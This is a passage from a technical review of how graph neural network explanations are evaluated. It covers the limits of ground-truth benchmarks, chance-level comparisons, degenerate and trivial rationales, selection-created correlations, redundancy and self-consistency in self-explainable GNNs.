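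*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect on BA-Shapes, a single graph with 80 five-node houses attached to a base of 300 nodes. The task is to classify each node as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or as outside the houses. For shoulder nodes, GNNExplainer had a ROC-AUC of 0.98 but an area of only 0.51 under the precision–recall curve. The study also found that papers use "accuracy" for different quantities, including the ROC-AUC, the rate of matching edges and the proportion of correct explanations.

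Choosing k, the size of the explanation, can also leak information. On synthetic data, researchers commonly set it from the known size of the motif. Himmelhuber and colleagues found that recall for shoulder nodes was 0.51 with 6 edges and 0.82 with 20. A chemist who does not know the mechanism cannot set k this way. Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend choosing it by a search on separate data.

### DIR's precision and the chance level

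Wu and colleagues reported these values of precision at 5 for DIR and two of the models they compared it with on Spurious-Motif:

| | Balanced | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.182 | 0.134 |
| Top-k pooling | 0.215 | 0.207 | 0.212 | 0.148 |
| DIR | 0.257 | 0.255 | 0.247 | 0.192 |

DIR had the highest precision in every setting, but a precision of 0.257 means that on average only 1.3 of the top five edges belong to the motif. At b = 0.9, only about one in five does.

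The chance level depends on the size of the graphs. A house has six edges, and the other motifs are probably similar in size. Training graphs average 35.4 edges, so a random selection would have a precision of about 6/35.4 = 0.17. Test graphs average 131.1 edges, which gives 6/131.1 = 0.05. (These are slight underestimates, because small graphs raise the average precision by more than large graphs lower it.)

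The same published score can indicate almost no skill or a good deal of it, depending on which graphs it was computed on. If the scores come from graphs of the training size, DIR scores 1.5 times chance on balanced data. At b = 0.9 it exceeds chance by 0.02, which is less than the reported variation of 0.044 between runs, and the attention model falls below chance. If the scores come from the test graphs, DIR scores 5.6 times chance on balanced data and 4.2 times at b = 0.9, where the attention model reaches 2.9 times.

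Wu and colleagues also conclude that DIR's advantage grows with the strength of the shortcut. Its lead over top-k pooling, the best of the other models here, grows in relative terms, from 20% on balanced data to 30% at b = 0.9, but hardly changes in absolute terms, from 0.042 to 0.044.

DIR's precision in the balanced column is almost the same as at b = 0.5 and b = 0.7, even though balanced data contain no shortcut. Most of its failure to find the motif must therefore come from something other than the shortcut, such as the difficulty of the task for this GNN or the change in graph size.

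Later scores are hard to compare with these. In 2025, Yue and colleagues also measured precision at 5, but their version of Spurious-Motif has 3,000 training graphs instead of 9,000 and averages 42.0 to 45.9 edges per graph, depending on b. With six-edge motifs, randomly chosen edges would average a precision of about 0.13 to 0.14.

Accuracies also differ between papers. At b = 0.7, DIR classified 43.4% of the test graphs correctly in its original paper, and 48.9% or 44.7% in experiments by Yue and colleagues, depending on the underlying GNN. Rationale scores can differ just as much. For GSAT with GIN at b = 0.5, Miao and colleagues reported an AUC about five points higher than Chen, Bian and colleagues did, which is a larger gap than some of the improvements reported for new methods.

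PrunE reports that more than 90% of the edges it marked were spurious, but it also gives no chance level. In the 40-edge graph above, 34 edges are spurious, so on average 85% of edges marked at random would be spurious.

### When the model does not use the answer

Faber and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. A trained GNN may not use the ground-truth edges at all, in which case an explainer that describes the GNN correctly will get a low score. They identify five pitfalls, which small examples can illustrate.

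Every graph in the BA-2Motifs benchmark contains either a house or a cycle. A network can use its bias terms (constants added to the class scores regardless of the input) to predict "cycle" by default, and switch to "house" only when it finds a house. It then labels a graph "cycle" because it has found no house, so no edge supports the prediction. The benchmark still counts the cycle as the right explanation, so an explainer that correctly gives the cycle no importance scores zero.

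Redundant evidence in a graph can lower the score of a correct explanation. Suppose a molecule has two NO₂ groups and one is enough for the label. If the network relies on only one and the benchmark lists both as the answer, an explanation that identifies exactly the group the network uses has a recall of 50%. Scoring each explanation against the valid answer it matches best, as Agarwal and colleagues do, fixes this case if the designers have listed every valid answer.

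Some answers are easy to find without using the GNN. In BA-Shapes, a node at the top of a house is within two steps of every other node in the house, so selecting the nearest edges recovers much of the answer. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a comparison of explainers for node classification, reports that simple techniques such as personalised PageRank perform best on the widely used synthetic benchmarks. Personalised PageRank ranks nodes by how often a random walk that keeps restarting at the target node visits them. It uses only the graph, so a high score cannot show that it gives any insight into the network.

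A weak model may never have learned to use the subgraph that counts as the right answer. At b = 0.9, the attention model in the DIR experiments classified 33.5% of the test graphs correctly, which is the accuracy it would get by relying only on the base. Its rationales had a low precision of 0.134, but they might still accurately show what the model used.

Lastly, the architecture may be unsuited to the task. A network that averages the features of each node's neighbours cannot count neighbours with identical features, since the average over two is the same as the average over ten. If the label depends on that count, the network's predictions must be based on other evidence or be no better than chance, and the counted edges do not explain them in either case.

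Faber and colleagues propose three benchmarks in which a GNN should need the ground-truth edges to do well. They call these benchmarks infection, community and saturation in their published code.

- In infection, some nodes carry an infection and the label of each node is its distance from the nearest one. The answer is the shortest path between them, and a GNN can hardly work out the distance without it.
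- In community, the task is to identify the community that a node belongs to. The evidence is spread over many connections, so an explainer has to credit a whole neighbourhood and not a single pattern.
- In saturation, some evidence counts for a class and some against it, as when a node's label depends on whether it has more red or more blue neighbours. An explainer should give importance to both colours. When one colour has a large majority, removing a single edge barely changes the prediction, and methods based on small changes can miss evidence that matters.

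The code uses four GNN layers by default but only one for the experiment on negative evidence, which limits the evidence to a node's direct neighbours. *GraphFramEx* (2022) lists five explainers in the study by Faber and colleagues, including GNNExplainer and integrated gradients, and gives GNN accuracies between 0.81 and 1.00. Most of the models had therefore learned their tasks well, but at an accuracy of 0.81 nearly a fifth of the predictions are wrong, and the ground truth may not explain those.

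### When the motif is larger than the evidence

A related problem is how much of a motif a GNN needs. Himmelhuber and colleagues trained a three-layer GCN on BA-Shapes and measured the entropy of its predictions when given only part of the graph. Lower entropy means a more confident prediction.

| Input | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
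| Everything within the GNN's reach | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| The node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

For shoulder nodes, the GNN was slightly more confident when given the node's entire surroundings than when given the house alone. For top nodes, the house lowered the entropy by only 0.04 compared with the node by itself. The triangle or the square alone also led to the correct class for most shoulder nodes, with entropy about as low as with the full house. An explainer that returns just the triangle may have found everything the GNN needs, but the benchmark counts half of the house's edges as missing.

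Himmelhuber and colleagues propose searching for the smallest motif on which the trained GNN makes a confident and correct prediction, and using that as the ground truth. This would make the comparison fairer to explainers, but the ground truth would depend on the trained network and could change with retraining. The comparison could therefore no longer test whether a method has found the causal subgraph, which is a property of the data.

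They also checked whether the GNN still predicts the same class from the final explanation. With GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes, the class changed for 19% of the explanations, and for 66% of those for top nodes when the explanation had six edges. The figures were 39% for CF-GNNExplainer and 18% for PGExplainer. So an explanation can overlap with the planted house and still lead the same network to predict a different class.

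### Decisive and sensitive patterns

Zhu and colleagues give names to the two things that these comparisons tend to confuse. A decisive pattern is the part of the input that determines the label, whichever model makes the prediction. In a graph that splits into a causal and a spurious part, it is the causal subgraph. A sensitive pattern is the part that most influences a particular model. For a model f and an input G, they define it as the subset R, up to a chosen size, that maximises

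|f(G) − f(G without R)| − |f(G) − f(R)|

The first term is large if removing R changes the prediction, and the second is small if R alone preserves it. Two models trained on the same data share their decisive patterns, but their sensitive patterns can differ.

The study covers 13 explanation methods, eight post-hoc and five self-explainable. Zhu and colleagues applied them to three kinds of network and the four scientific datasets above, with ten training runs for each combination. SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer ran on only two of the datasets because they were too slow for the others. On Tau3Mu, SubgraphX needed more than 72 hours for a single run.

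They measured decisive patterns by comparing each method's ranking with the annotated answer, using ROC-AUC for three datasets and precision at 20 for PLBind. For sensitive patterns they used a score based on removing or isolating the top-ranked points. It equals 50 when removing those points costs the model as much accuracy as keeping only them. The following results are for EGNN, one of the three networks:

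| Dataset | Method | Match with the answer | Sensitivity of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActsTrack | SubgraphX (post-hoc) | 62.9 | 92.0 |
| ActsTrack | LRI-Gaussian (self-explainable) | 92.9 | 90.9 |
| PLBind | Integrated gradients (post-hoc) | 60.7 | 86.0 |
| PLBind | LRI-Gaussian (self-explainable) | 74.4 | 55.0 |
| SynMol | CIGA (self-explainable) | 62.2 | 55.4 |

A rationale that matches the known answer well can still have little influence on the model, and the reverse also happens. On ActsTrack, SubgraphX found points that strongly influenced the model, but few of them were the annotated muon hits. On PLBind, LRI-Gaussian matched the binding site best of all the methods tested on that network, yet its own predictions were barely more sensitive to the points it selected than to the rest.

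LRI-Gaussian adds learned amounts of noise to the points' coordinates and treats points that tolerate little noise as important. It matched the known answer best in 9 of the 12 combinations of dataset and network. The comparison probably favours it, because LRI was the only family of methods designed for point clouds and comes from the same earlier work as the four datasets, while Zhu and colleagues had to adapt the other methods themselves.

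The same caution applies to CIGA, the only causal method in the study. Its AUC ranged from 41% to 62% on SynMol and ActsTrack, with standard deviations of more than 20 points between runs. Guessing would give 50%, so CIGA did not reliably find the decisive pattern in any of these tests. Zhu and colleagues tried extensive tuning, so default settings alone don't explain the poor results, but the results may reflect the adaptation more than the causal objective.

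Zhu and colleagues trained 50 models for each network on SynMol and ActsTrack to test whether ordinary models rely on the decisive pattern. They then treated the annotated answer as the explanation and measured the models' sensitivity to it. The scores were generally low, even though some of the models were 98% accurate, and they varied widely between models that differed only in their random starting weights. Removing everything except a few muon hits creates an unusual input, which could partly explain the low scores, but the variation between equally trained models is harder to explain that way.

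If this variation comes from the quirks of each model, averaging the explanations of several models should cancel the quirks and leave what the models share. Zhu and colleagues averaged over ten models, and the averaged explanations matched the known answer better in nearly every case. With integrated gradients and EGNN on SynMol, the AUC rose from 78.6% to 91.9%. Running an explainer ten times on one model helped much less, so the benefit came from using different models rather than from averaging out the explainer's randomness.

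Averaging explanations across models cannot remove a shortcut that all the models have learned. If ten models all classify house-motif graphs by their tree bases, the averaged explanation will highlight the tree.

Zhu and colleagues also applied post-hoc explainers to models trained with LRI. They write that, with every explainer, the explanations matched the known answer better than those of ordinary models. But their averages improved in 20 of 24 comparisons and declined in four, including a large drop from 71.6% to 42.1% for PGExplainer on SynMol. The results still suggest that this kind of training makes a model depend more on the decisive pattern.

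In a last experiment, they trained 150 models of varying quality for each dataset and network. The match between the explanations and the known answers improved roughly linearly with the models' accuracy. An inaccurate model is a poor guide to what determines the label, whichever explainer is used.

### What a match or a mismatch shows

If a rationale matches a planted house, the extractor has found the pattern that determines the label in those graphs, but the prediction may not depend on the house. Whether it does would be easy to tell if the classifier received only the matching edges. Often it also receives others, such as the many base edges that GSAT lets through.

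A rationale may differ from the known answer for at least three reasons. The method may have failed to find the model's evidence, the model may rely on something other than the answer, or the answer may be incomplete or larger than necessary. Test accuracy can help to separate these causes. Suppose the rationale is a tree base. If the model does no better than guessing on graphs with random bases, it probably relies on the base, and the rationale correctly identifies its evidence. If the model classifies almost all of these graphs correctly, it must be using information about the motif, and a rationale that consists only of the base leaves out that evidence.

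Whether a mismatch with the known answer is a fault also depends on the method's purpose. Faber and colleagues consider explainers meant to describe a given GNN, for which a mismatch may not be a fault. DIR and CIGA are meant to find the causal subgraph, so they fail if they return the base, even when the base is exactly what their classifiers use.

### The case for keeping planted answers

Faber and colleagues themselves built better benchmarks in response to these objections, and Agarwal and colleagues designed ShapeGGen to avoid three of the five pitfalls (redundant evidence, weak models and trivial answers).

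A claim to have recovered the causal subgraph is a claim about the data, so the only direct way to check it is to compare the result with a known causal subgraph. Removing parts of the input shows how the model reacts, and accuracy on new data shows how often the model is right, but neither identifies the causal subgraph.

The argument holds only if the model has learned the task. Zhu and colleagues call strong predictive performance a prerequisite for finding both kinds of pattern. Accuracy must also be measured on data in which the shortcut fails, because a model can do well on the training graphs without recognising the motif.

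Few published results on Spurious-Motif meet this condition. At b = 0.9, where guessing gives 33%, DIR reached 39.9% test accuracy in its original paper, and even GMT-sam with its new classifier reached only 55.8% with GIN. The precision and AUC values for these models therefore come from classifiers that were wrong on about 60% and 44% of the test graphs. These values can show that one extractor ranks motif edges better than another, but they are weak evidence of how well a method finds the causal subgraph when its classifier is accurate.

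BA-2Motifs has the opposite problem. SMGNN, for example, classifies most of the dataset's graphs correctly, but a model can do this by detecting only one of the two motifs (a house or a cycle) and assigning all remaining graphs to the other class. Adding a third class of graphs with neither motif would prevent this, because a model would then need positive evidence of a house or a cycle to assign a graph to either original class.

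## How selected subgraphs fail as explanations

A self-explainable GNN can classify almost every graph correctly and predict from a small subgraph alone, yet return a subgraph that has nothing to do with how it computed the label. Azzolin and colleagues built the RBGV dataset to demonstrate this. Each graph has red and blue nodes with random edges between them, plus one green and one violet node with no edges. The label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and 0 otherwise. The presence of the green and violet nodes gives no information about the label because they occur in every graph.

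### Rationales that encode the label

A model can solve this task in two steps:

1. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes. It selects the violet node if there are more blue ones, and the green node otherwise.
2. The classifier outputs 1 for a violet node and 0 for a green one.

For a graph with seven blue nodes and five red ones, the extractor selects the violet node and the classifier correctly outputs 1. The classifier predicts from this rationale alone, as the formula f(G) = g(e(G)) requires. But the extractor did the counting, and the violet node shows the user nothing about the counts. Azzolin and colleagues call this a degenerate explanation because it signals the predicted label and omits the evidence for it.

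This rationale is unfaithful, which can be established without measurement. A model that used only the green and violet nodes could do no better than guess, so an accurate model must have used something else. The choice of colours is also arbitrary. A model that selects green for a blue majority and violet otherwise is just as accurate, so two equally good models can give opposite explanations of the same graph.

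Ordinary message passing cannot bring the counts to the green and violet nodes, because they have no neighbours. The extractor needs a graph-wide operation, such as adding a pooled vector to every node before scoring. In a connected graph, enough layers of message passing can have the same effect.

### When a degenerate rationale is optimal

Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a solution can reach the lowest possible value of the training objective, penalties included, averaged over the data distribution. They make three assumptions:

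- A fixed rule determines the label of every graph, without noise.
- The extractor is hard, which means that every node gets either the highest score or the lowest, and at least one gets the highest. (For GSAT and related models, the lowest score is the neutral level r.)
- For each class there is a different node that occurs in every graph, like the green and violet nodes. Azzolin and colleagues call these nodes an anchor set.

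The theorem covers five architectures: GSAT, LRI, GMT-lin, SMGNN and CAL. SMGNN adds the same penalty for each selected node, so the nonempty rationale with the smallest penalty is a single node. In GSAT, LRI and GMT-lin, a node at the neutral level r adds no penalty, and a node with score 1 adds ln(1/r) times the penalty weight. At r = 0.7, the penalty before weighting is 0.36 for one anchor node and 1.78 for the five nodes of a house. The proof for these three models assumes that the classifier receives the scores directly, and it leaves out the random sampling used in training.

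CAL has no size penalty. Its complement classifier can turn every complement into a vector of zeros and give all classes the same probability. Adding the complement of another graph then has no effect, and all three of CAL's losses are zero. The true causal subgraph could also bring the losses to zero, so CAL's objective does not favor it over other subgraphs that do the same.

A second theorem applies even when no nodes occur in every graph. The extractor can use different small patterns in different graphs, as long as every graph contains at least one pattern reserved for its class. If none of these patterns is larger than the ground-truth rationale, selecting them gives all five models a risk at least as low as selecting the ground truth. For instance, the extractor could select a carbon–carbon pair to mark a molecule as mutagenic and a carbon–hydrogen pair to mark it as harmless. Both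 pairs are smaller than an NO₂ group, so a size penalty favours them.

Neither theorem covers DIR, because it keeps a fixed share of each graph and so cannot shrink its rationale to one node. But a larger rationale can still encode the label through the choice of edges or nodes.

### Why swapping and invariance allow it

The causal and invariant objectives described earlier target spurious links in the data, but the extractor creates the link between the violet node and the label. Applying those objectives to the red and blue graphs shows that they do little to restrict the extractor.

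DIR, GREA and CAL select the rationale before they swap the complement. The violet node keeps its label whichever complement it is paired with, so the loss stays at zero. INVRAT compares a predictor that is given the environment with one that is not, but both predict perfectly from the violet node, so the rationale passes INVRAT's test. CIGA trains rationales to be alike within a class and different between classes, and the green and violet nodes meet both conditions exactly. CIGAv2 also rewards the complement for predicting the label, and here the complement contains all the red and blue nodes.

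Penalties that compare real environments can still influence the rule hidden in the extractor. If the extractor relied on a shortcut and signalled the result through the violet node, the link between violet and the label would vary between environments, and the penalty would increase. Accuracy on new data could then improve even though the rationale still contained only a violet or a green node. Swapping offers less protection because the extractor does not run again after the swap.

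LECI's label term penalises evidence about the label in the complement, so it discourages the degenerate solution. A complement that contains every red and blue node reveals the label, so the extractor has to move some of them into the rationale. Work on text rationales proposed a similar remedy. Azzolin and colleagues object that this remedy also encourages the extractor to include redundant and spurious material, and that preliminary experiments with DIR suggest it may not be enough. But DIR is a poor test of the remedy because the loss of its complement classifier is not used to train the extractor.

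Another remedy from outside graph learning is to train a classifier on random parts of the input, so that it learns how well each part predicts the label before an extractor can assign that part a meaning. Azzolin and colleagues point out that this works badly for counting tasks. If the label is the majority node colour, for example, removing random nodes can change the majority from blue to red and make the original label wrong.

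### Degenerate rationales in ordinary training

The theorems show that degenerate solutions can be optimal, but training may reach another solution. Azzolin and colleagues therefore trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN with their usual losses, choosing settings that encourage small rationales. They rejected a rationale as insufficient if they found that adding some of the complement to it changed the model's prediction. SST2P is a version of the sentiment graphs in which every graph contains one isolated comma and one isolated full stop.

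| Dataset | Model | Test accuracy | Rejected | Typical rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | DIR, 1% kept | 98.0% | 70.2% | green or violet node |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | green or violet node |
| MNIST superpixels | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | the digit |
| MNIST superpixels | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | background patches |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | single atoms |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | single atoms |
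| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | the whole graph |
| SST2P | DIR, 10% kept | 82.5% | 49.5% | punctuation and stop words |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | emotional words |

On the MNIST graphs, SMGNN's scores had an AUC of 43.2% against the ground truth, compared with 82.5% for GSAT. The low AUC alone is weak evidence that SMGNN's explanations fail, because background patches can be real evidence for a digit. But in 99.5% of cases, SMGNN's predictions depended on patches outside the selected subgraph. The test that showed this accepted nearly all of GSAT's rationales on the same dataset, so it does not reject everything.

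Whether SMGNN and GSAT select useful subgraphs depends on the dataset. SMGNN failed on the digits but picked out sensible words on SST2P. GSAT found the digits but returned weakly informative single atoms on MUTAG and entire sentences on SST2P. GSAT's rejection rate of zero on SST2P is uninformative, because a rationale that includes the whole graph has no complement that could change the prediction.

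DIR's results show that keeping a fixed share of the graph protects against this failure only if the share is large enough. Azzolin and colleagues cut the share from 50% to 1% on RBGV and from 60% to 10% on SST2P, and accuracy fell by only about two points each time. But on MUTAG, keeping only 1% reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 53.5%, so training does not always find a way to encode the label in the selected subgraph. Accuracy on the digits was 20.0%, but it was only 41.8% even with DIR's standard settings.

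Azzolin and colleagues also showed that someone who controls the training can plant misleading rationales, including ones that match the human answer, with little or no loss of accuracy.

### Correlations that the selection creates

An extractor can develop the red–blue code gradually. Suppose that 100 graphs of class 1 and 100 of class 0 all contain both a triangle and a square. Before training, the extractor happens to select the triangle in 60 graphs of class 1 and in 40 of class 0. The triangle is independent of the label in the data, but a graph whose selected rationale is the triangle now has a 60% probability of being in class 1. The classifier learns this correlation, and the shared loss then rewards the extractor for selecting triangles even more often in class 1. If this continues, the selected shape ends up encoding the label.

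Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe this mechanism for text and graphs. For a pattern T that is irrelevant to the label Y, and an extractor e,

P(Y | T) = P(Y), but possibly P(Y | T, e) ≠ P(Y)

Rationales can contain a spurious correlation even when the dataset has none. In one example, the extractor selected only a full stop from a positive beer review, and the classifier had learned to treat the full stop as a sign of a positive label.

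Liu and colleagues' main experiment used beer reviews labelled by the reviewer's opinion of the aroma. They trained an extractor to select about 10% of the words, without rewarding it for choosing useful ones, and trained a classifier on the resulting fragments. This classifier reached about 95% accuracy, close to that of one trained on full reviews. The full-review classifier scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment.

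This experiment gives less direct evidence than it seems to. The 95% was accuracy on the training data, and the classifier did much worse on the validation set, so it may have memorised accidental features of the fragments. Nothing in the experiment would have made the extractor select different patterns for different labels. The 58% may also understate the sentiment in the fragments, because the other classifier was trained only on full reviews.

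A second experiment tests the claim more directly. Liu and colleagues trained an additional extractor, the attacker, to find passages that would make the classifier predict the wrong class. The attacker succeeded very often on ordinary models trained on beer reviews. For example, if a model associates full stops with a positive label, the attacker only needs to select a full stop from a negative review.

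The repair adds one term to the classifier's loss, which trains it to give all classes equal probability on every passage the attacker selects. This makes irrelevant patterns useless as signals and removes the extractor's reward for selecting them. After this training, the attacker's success rate fell to around 50%.

The extra term could also damage real evidence, because the attacker may select a positive phrase from a negative review. Liu and colleagues show that the damage is limited if positive phrases are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the worst case, half the training signals for such a phrase push the predicted probability of the positive class towards 1 and half push it towards 0.5. The best compromise is 0.75, which still favours the correct class.

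On graphs, they report the following averages over five runs. FR is a stronger method that shares one encoder between the extractor and the classifier. The F1 score measures agreement with the planted motif.

| Dataset | Model | F1 without repair | F1 with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | standard | 36.4 ± 3.8 | 40.0 ± 2.5 |
| BA-2Motifs | FR | 39.6 ± 5.2 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| GOODMotif | standard | 43.2 ± 3.6 | 44.6 ± 2.5 |
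| GOODMotif | FR | 44.3 ± 3.6 | 46.1 ± 3.9 |

All four scores rose, but each by less than the larger of its two standard deviations. Liu and colleagues' attack success rates come from text, so the link between these small gains and correlations created by selection is indirect. On BA-2Motifs, the standard model classified 95.2% of graphs correctly, although only 36.5% of what it selected belonged to the motif. In a random selection of the same size, about 20% would have belonged to the motif.

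### The smallest subgraph that keeps the label

Suppose the classifier gives every graph, including every subgraph, its true label, so the extractor cannot pass it the label in code. On the red–blue task, it would label a lone violet node 0 because there is no blue majority, so the extractor could no longer use violet to signal 1. The smallest rationale for a graph with seven blue nodes and five red ones would then be a single blue node, since one blue node outnumbers zero red ones. That node does not explain the prediction, because graphs with a red majority usually contain blue nodes too.

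Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, call such a rationale a trivial explanation. Writing f(G) for the label that the model gives to G, a subgraph R is a trivial explanation if

- f(R) = f(G)
- no smaller subgraph of G also gets the label f(G)

With a true-label classifier, hard selection and perfect accuracy, the objectives of GISST, GSAT, LRI and GMT provably reach their minimum if and only if every rationale is a trivial explanation.

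They compare this with a stricter notion from formal logic, the prime implicant explanation. R is a prime implicant explanation if

- f(R′) = f(G) for every R′ that contains R and lies within G
- no smaller part of R has this property

A prime implicant explanation must preserve the predicted label whatever other parts of the graph are present, while a trivial explanation must preserve it only when the rest of the graph is removed.

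One classifier outputs 1 if a graph has at least one edge, and another outputs 1 if a graph has no isolated node. Both output 1 for a triangle.

| Explanation of a triangle | "There is an edge" | "No node is isolated" |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | any one edge | any one edge |
| Prime implicant | any one edge | any two edges |

A single edge with its two end nodes satisfies both rules. Adding the triangle's third node without its edges breaks only the second rule, so the prime implicant explanation for that rule needs two edges, which together reach all three nodes. The two classifiers disagree about any graph that contains an edge and an isolated node. But their trivial explanations are the same for every graph to which they give the same label, so even explanations from thousands of such graphs would not show how the classifiers differ.

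Trivial explanations can also select the wrong part of the graph. If nodes 1 and 2 share an edge and node 3 has no edges, the second classifier outputs 0, and a user would expect node 3 as the explanation. But node 1 or node 2 alone is an equally valid trivial explanation, because any node is isolated once it is taken out of the graph.

The two notions agree for a positive prediction that depends only on whether some pattern exists, such as a benzene ring. This applies to positive predictions in the motif tasks used in most of this literature. The result does not extend to negative predictions. For a molecule with no benzene ring, any single atom is a trivial explanation, because one atom does not contain a ring either.

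Even where the notions agree, a trivial explanation may leave out evidence that the model could have used just as well. In the triangle, removing the selected edge does not change the answer to "is there an edge?" because two edges remain. The explanation therefore scores zero on a faithfulness measure that requires the prediction to depend on the selected part.

Training for prime implicant explanations is impractical. Checking one involves the model's output on every graph between R and G, and for the rule "no node is isolated" the explanation grows with the graph. Azzolin and colleagues instead add a second channel, a sparse linear model that sums the graph's node features, and combine the two channels with a small logic-based network. The subgraph then only has to explain patterns of edges, while the linear model can represent a rule such as "more blue than red".

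On synthetic data, the combined models, called Dual-Channel GNNs, relied on the channels that suited each task. On a red–blue majority task they used the linear rule, and switching it off reduced accuracy from 100% to 50%. They used the subgraph for motifs, and both channels for a task that required a cycle and at least two red nodes. On five real datasets, their performance was within two points of the ordinary self-explainable models, sometimes above and sometimes below. The fix depends on the non-structural part of the task being simple enough for the second channel, and the subgraph channel still produces trivial explanations.

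### Redundant rationales

A rationale can also fail in the opposite way, by including too much. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) examine why models that differ only in their random seed explain the same graph differently. They attribute the differences to redundancy, which results from weak constraints on the rationale's size. If the rationale has room for irrelevant edges, each model includes different ones.

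In a later paper, Tai and colleagues give two reasons why the constraint tends to be weak. First, the graphs in a dataset vary, so a penalty that removes all the excess from one molecule may cut needed atoms from another. Second, researchers choose the strength of the penalty by validation accuracy, which extra edges often barely reduce, so they have no strong reason to choose a penalty that removes those edges. For example, SMGNN's accuracy on BA-2Motifs hardly varied over a range of weaker penalties.

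Rationales differ greatly in size between methods. On Mutagenicity, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, an attention network's masks retained 89% on Tai and colleagues' measure of size, while SMGNN's retained 20%. SMGNN's masks also agreed better with the known toxic groups, with an AUC of 98.1% compared with 91.7%. GSAT's sizes are harder to interpret, because GSAT gives even neutral edges a score near r.

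The 2025 paper concludes that redundancy is hard to eliminate but that combining the explanations of several models reduces the harm. Like the averaging that Zhu and colleagues tested on scientific data, this method keeps any shortcut that all the models share. The combined explanation also describes what the models have in common, so it is less useful to an auditor who needs to know why one particular model made its prediction.

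### Rationales that change when fed back

Feeding the rationale back into the model that selected it is a way to look for unreliable edges that takes less computation. The extractor gives each edge a score m₁ in the original graph, and the same model then gives the edge a new score m₂ in the masked graph. If the rationale contains all the evidence the model used, the two scores should be similar. When they differ, the explanation is self-inconsistent.

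Tai and colleagues found such changes in four models that control the rationale in different ways: attention (GAT), causal training (CAL), a size penalty (SMGNN) and an information penalty (GSAT). The changes occur because the mask alters the messages from which the extractor computes its scores.

To explain why motif edges stay stable while others change, Tai and colleagues suggest that training gives some edges a lasting signal to be included and others a lasting signal to be excluded. They suggest that the remaining edges have no signal, so their scores depend on whatever surrounds them. To test this, they measured how closely changes in an edge's score followed changes in neighbouring edges' scores. With a weak size penalty, the relation was stronger for edges outside the motif. With the strongest penalty, which also reduced accuracy sharply, it could be stronger for motif edges.

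The pattern fits the hypothesis but does not establish it. The scores of neighbouring edges both depend on the vector of the node they share, so they would be somewhat correlated even if the hypothesis were false.

The proposed repair, Self-Denoising, lowers the scores of unstable edges:

new score = max(0, m₁ × (1 − η |m₁ − m₂|))

where η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that η = 1 and a base edge scores 0.9 in the first pass and 0.4 in the second. Its new score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A motif edge that scores 0.8 and then 0.78 keeps a score of 0.78, so it now ranks above the base edge.

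The effect on Mutagenicity was as follows. "Prediction change" measures how far predictions shift when only the explanation remains, and lower values are better.

| Method | AUC before | AUC after | Prediction change before | Prediction change after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 91.7 | 93.1 | 0.37 | 1.22 |
| CAL | 96.4 | 96.9 | 2.06 | 2.47 |
| SMGNN | 98.1 | 98.5 | 1.72 | 1.28 |
| GSAT | 99.0 | 99.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

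With GIN as the underlying network, the correction raised the AUC in all 16 comparisons across four datasets. The largest gain was 3.9 points, for GAT on the Benzene data, but on Mutagenicity no gain exceeded the variation between runs. Before the correction, CAL had the lowest AUC of the four methods on three datasets, so causal training brought no visible advantage. The correction added 4–6% to the computation, compared with about 400% for an ensemble of five models.

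For GAT and CAL, the corrected explanations matched the known answer more closely but preserved the predictions less well. The original classifier received the uncorrected mask, so Self-Denoising may hide edges that contributed to the prediction. Tai and colleagues also tried briefly retraining the classifier on the corrected masks. This brings the displayed explanation closer to what the classifier receives, and accuracy improved in every case except GSAT on BA-2Motifs, where it was already 100%.

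Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, argue that faithfulness is closely tied to self-consistency and so can be trained for directly. Their method fine-tunes the model to reproduce its own explanations. The red–blue example shows why this cannot guarantee faithfulness. An extractor could count colours as before but, when it finds no red or blue nodes, select whichever of the green and violet nodes is present. Every rationale would then be degenerate, yet the extractor would reproduce it exactly when given it as input.

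### Failures of the objective and failures of training

Better optimisation would not prevent degenerate or trivial explanations, because both can minimise the objective exactly. The objective has to change, for example by penalising evidence left outside the selected subgraph. Correlations created by selection depend partly on training, because a planted motif and an arbitrary code can both give a low loss, and chance events early in training may decide which one the model learns.

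The reason for redundancy depends on the model. GAT and CAL have no size penalty, so an edge that their classifiers ignore adds nothing to the loss and may stay. SMGNN's objective penalizes every edge, even when the penalty is weak, so useless edges that remain are a sign of incomplete training. None of the four objectives compares the scores from a first and second pass. Self-inconsistency mostly affects edges that the prediction does not depend on.

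| Failure | Source | Effect of a stronger size penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Label encoding | objective | worse |
| Trivial explanations | objective | worse |
| Selection-created correlations | mainly training | unclear |
| Redundancy | no size penalty, or incomplete training | better |
| Self-inconsistency | edges that the objective leaves undetermined | better at first, then worse |

The penalty has opposite effects because it does not measure relevance. On the red–blue task, a rationale that shows all 12 red and blue nodes and one that shows only the violet node can both give a classification loss of zero, so any penalty favours the violet node. On similar molecules, SMGNN's scores ranked the toxic groups almost perfectly in Tai and colleagues' experiments, but when Azzolin and colleagues tuned it for small rationales, it returned single atoms, three quarters of which failed their test.

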